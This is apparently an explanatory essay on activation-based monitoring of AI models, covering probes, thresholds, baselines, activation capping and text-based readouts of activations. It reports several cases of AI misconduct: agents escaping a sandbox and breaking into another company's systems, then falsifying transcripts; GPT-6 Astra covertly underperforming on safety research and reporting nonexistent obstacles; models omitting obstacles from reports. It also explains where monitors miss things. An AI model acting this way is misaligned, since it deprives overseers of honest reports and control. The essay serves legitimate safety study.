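Anthropic made a different choice for biological weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that keeping missed cases very low means accepting a significant number of false alarms, even after months of work on the classifiers, and that biologists joke about how restrictive the company's models are. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the statement in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). An operator can soften this trade-off with several thresholds. The operator might only log a moderately unusual request, send a more unusual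 one to a reviewer, and block only the most extreme.

A threshold that suits short requests can fail on long ones. If a detector scores every token and raises an alarm when any score is too high, longer inputs give it more chances to be wrong. At a false positive rate of 0.001% per token, an input of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm about 1% of the time if the errors were independent. Averaging the scores avoids this, but a short harmful passage then has little effect on the average. Kramár and colleagues found both problems when they tested their probes on inputs of up to about a million tokens:

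| How the probe combines token scores | False alarms, short inputs | False alarms, long inputs | Attacks missed, short inputs | Attacks missed, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

The probes in the table also differ in other ways, but the pattern matches the arithmetic. None of the three was trained on long inputs. A baseline fitted to short conversations could fail in the same way when users start pasting in whole books or code repositories.

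### A cheap screen before a costly check

A more careful check is practical if operators run it on only a few requests. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts requests that score below the lower threshold and treats those above the higher one as attacks. It sends the rest to a separate language model, which classifies them.

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model, because it reuses activations that Gemini already computes. Sending about 8% of the test cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. At 10 million requests a day, 8% would still be 800,000 calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

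A second stage that reviews alerts can remove most false alarms, but it can't recover anything the first stage missed. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a two-stage system for computer network security. The first stage reduced two days of network events to 153 alerts, or 0.02% of the total, which Gemini 4 then examined. Across three simulated networks, Gemini 4 removed 56% to 75% of the remaining false alarms without dismissing any real attack. But in the main test, the whole system caught only 67% of attacks, because the first stage had missed the rest. To limit the harm from wrong verdicts, the system sent alerts that were alarming enough to human analysts regardless of Gemini 4's verdict. These included 102 of the 127 attacks that the first stage found.

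Screening requests first would make some slow detectors of mechanistic anomalies practical. At 10 million requests a day, Keenan and colleagues' influence method would occupy about 3,000 high-end processors, but about 30 would be enough if a low-compute screen sent it only 1% of requests.

For mechanistic anomalies, the second stage also has to examine something other than text, because a language model that only reads the conversation could dismiss the cases that the first stage correctly flagged. The two stages should make different kinds of mistake. If unfamiliar topics cause false alarms in both, the second stage will confirm many of the first stage's false alarms.

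### Keeping the baseline current

A baseline describes one version of a model. Even a small update can shift the activations enough that the old threshold flags too many normal requests. Suppose a detector uses 100 unrelated activations to calculate a Mahalanobis distance, with a threshold that 1% of normal requests exceed. An update then moves the average of each activation by half a standard deviation, which would be hard to notice in any one of them. The squared distance of a normal request rises by 25 on average, and the detector flags roughly a quarter of normal requests.

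Developers can run the old trusted inputs through the new model and fit a new baseline, but they have to check again that the model behaves well on those inputs for the intended reasons. For example, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz's review of OpenAI's safety documentation for two language models, notes that the models performed about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. A developer who assumed that the update had changed nothing important could have included those incomplete reports in the new baseline as normal.

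New tasks can make a baseline obsolete even if the weights stay the same. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on problems for long periods. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring access, it built new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. Similarly, each step might fall within a baseline fitted to individual replies even when the sequence is unusual.

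To keep up with changing usage, developers can use recent traffic mainly to adjust the detector's threshold, and keep the trusted set as a fixed collection of examples that people have checked. Adding each day's traffic to the trusted set automatically is less safe, because the detector would gradually learn to accept any anomaly that kept recurring. A sudden rise in alarms should also prompt a check for ordinary causes. If the share of flagged requests jumps from 0.01% to 1% overnight, a new group of users or a software change is a more likely explanation than a hundredfold rise in misbehaviour.

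### What developers run now

The best-documented production monitors that read activations are probes trained on known harms. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in the public version of Gemini. These probes learn from labelled attacks and harmless requests, so they can recognise a familiar kind of misuse even when the model processes it normally. A baseline of normal processing needs no examples of harm, but it responds to anything unusual rather than to misuse specifically.

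Probes are also less reliable when the harm they were trained to detect takes an unfamiliar form. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6% of ordinary short attacks, but 42% of those that another language model had rewritten as stories. They studied only what users type and left probes on the model's replies to future work.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning is more developed than monitoring its activations, but it is becoming less dependable. Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and considers this a reason to improve and deploy monitors that read activations directly. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI is also investigating activation monitoring. The company has brought in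 the interpretability firm Goodfire to analyse its models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

An incident in July 2026 suggests how new this work is. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that the words "activation" and "interpretability" never appear in the 91-page investigation by the nonprofit evaluator METR. The investigators relied mostly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, and METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

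### Drift from the usual persona

The Assistant Axis is closer to a baseline of normal processing. Developers train chat models to play the character of a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that measures how far the model is from this character at any moment. They studied three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

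They found the direction in four steps:

1. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a reviewer, a pirate and a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under five different instructions, which gave 1,200 responses.
2. Another language model judged whether each response really expressed the character, and the researchers discarded those that didn't.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining responses for each character, and did the same for the model's ordinary responses.
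4. They subtracted the average for all the fully played characters from the average for the ordinary assistant.

The result is the Assistant Axis. Projecting a reply onto this axis gives a single number that is high when the model is acting as the assistant and low when it is acting as something else. The method needs examples of other characters but none of harmful behaviour.

Lu and colleagues then had language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The three models stayed close to the assistant when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply.

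Drift made harmful replies more likely, but did not reliably lead to them. In one experiment, a model first played a character and then received one of 440 harmful requests. The correlation between its position on the axis in the first turn and the rate of harmful answers in the second was between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies near the assistant's end of the axis were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

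An alarm based on this axis would therefore go off often for people who were discussing their feelings or asking for fiction in an unusual voice. Lu and colleagues instead tested a correction called activation capping, which moves the activations back when they drift too far:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where h is the list of activations in a layer, v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection. The cap τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 2 and the projection is 3, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 1, the minimum is −1, so the formula adds one unit of v and brings the projection up to 2.

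Capping worked best with τ set at the 25th percentile of the projections recorded while building the axis, and with the cap applied to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that used a persona to get around safety training, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. It did not lower performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In one replayed conversation, the uncapped Qwen encouraged a user's growing belief that they were discovering AI sentience, while the capped version answered more cautiously and suggested healthier behaviour.

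The chosen cap is also close to the average value for the assistant's replies, so capping probably adjusts many ordinary replies. This seems to do little damage, because a small correction is much less disruptive than a refusal. Capping can therefore work with a false positive rate that would be far too high for an alarm.

Capping is far from complete protection. Without it, the persona prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, so a 60% reduction still leaves more than a quarter of them working. The axis is also a single direction, and a model that did something harmful while keeping its usual character could look normal on it. Lu and colleagues suggest monitoring the projection during deployment, but they haven't tested this on frontier models or on models trained to reason at length, and they used simulated users.

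### Translating activations into text

Measuring a model along one axis can show that it has drifted, but not what it is representing instead. Several newer tools aim to identify this. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the Jacobian lens, a simpler tool that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers.

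*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two modified copies of the model and doesn't need labelled examples of what activations mean. The first copy receives the activations at one token and writes a description of them, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to carry information about the activations. The trained systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

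Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which prompts had been translated but their answers had not. The descriptions also mentioned suspicions of being tested that the model never wrote out. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, these suspicions appeared more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while written suspicions stayed near zero in most of them.

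The main weakness is that descriptions can contain confabulated details, such as the name of a specific king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions usually get the theme right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. An investigator can use these rules when reading one transcript closely, but an automatic monitor would face the base-rate problem again. If descriptions falsely mentioned deception in one request out of 1,000, a service with 10 million requests a day would get 10,000 false reports daily.

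The descriptions can also miss signs of an unusual mechanism, because they leave out 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations. As a baseline, an operator could record how often certain themes appear in descriptions of trusted runs and look for changes. This would detect a shift across many requests more reliably than a problem in a single one.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. His team has also moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

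### A deviation that monitors mostly missed

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI described a change in behaviour that nobody had planted. Staff noticed that when they asked GPT-6 Astra for help with safety research, it added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by models stalled for days, then progressed quickly when a researcher switched to another model.

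According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI gave Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names of variables and functions, the comments and the documentation. One version presented the work as safety research, and the other as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

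OpenAI then removed runs in which Astra had revealed its reluctance:

| Runs included | Gap in items completed |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without written decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without any written ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap therefore came from runs in which Astra's reasoning contained some ethical doubt but no stated decision to do less. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026), OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the problem as misalignment in the sessions where staff first noticed it. OpenAI found no evidence of a deliberate strategy to obstruct safety research, and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger.

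An internal baseline could have caught this only under demanding conditions. One condition is a trusted set from before the problem developed. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, so a baseline fitted to the finished model's work on safety research would have recorded the poor work as normal. A baseline fitted to its other coding work might have flagged all safety research as unusual, including the work Astra did properly.

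Researchers could use the matched tasks to get around this. They could measure how much the safety wording changes the activations of an early version of the model, which did equally well on both kinds of task, and subtract that from the same measurement in the finished model. This should cancel much of the effect of the topic and leave the part that training added. Some of that difference would still be harmless, because training also changes how a model represents many topics. To find out which part mattered, researchers could replace the activations in a safety run with those from the matched run and see whether the model completed more of the work.

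OpenAI tried a cruder intervention of this kind on the weights. IT之家 reports that the gap disappeared when researchers subtracted the weight change that came from one training dataset. The dataset is therefore a promising place to look for the mechanism, but further experiments did not show that the dataset alone could explain the behaviour, and OpenAI has not established the exact cause.

The baseline would also have needed to combine many runs. If every marked item were independent, researchers would need about 490 items in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16%. Items within one task usually succeed or fail together, so the real number would be higher. An alarm that checked each request separately might not go off, because Astra left most items unfinished even in the capabilities version.

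Flagging every sign of ethical doubt wouldn't have solved the problem either. In everyday use at OpenAI, doubt appeared in 7.9% of Astra's reasoning on safety tasks, but a written decision to withhold help without telling the user appeared in only 0.25% of safety requests. At most about 3% of the flagged requests would have contained such a decision. Doubt can also be appropriate, and an open refusal might have been the right response to some of the tasks, such as training a model to evade monitors. A useful detector would have had to recognise when doubt led Astra to do less work without disclosing it in the final report.

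### How much a lack of alarms proves

Developers also use monitoring as evidence that a model is safe, which requires knowing how much the monitor misses. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. In reviewing the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's risk report, METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples withheld from the public version led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

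The absence of alarms is stronger evidence that a model is safe when the monitor is more likely to detect a problem. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and a safe model would never set off the alarm. A period without alarms lowers that 10% to about 0.6% if a misaligned model would have set off the alarm 95% of the time, but only to about 8% if it would have done so 20% of the time. Developers can estimate the detection rate for planted backdoors or simulated sabotage, but nobody yet knows how closely it matches the rate for failures that arise in ordinary training.
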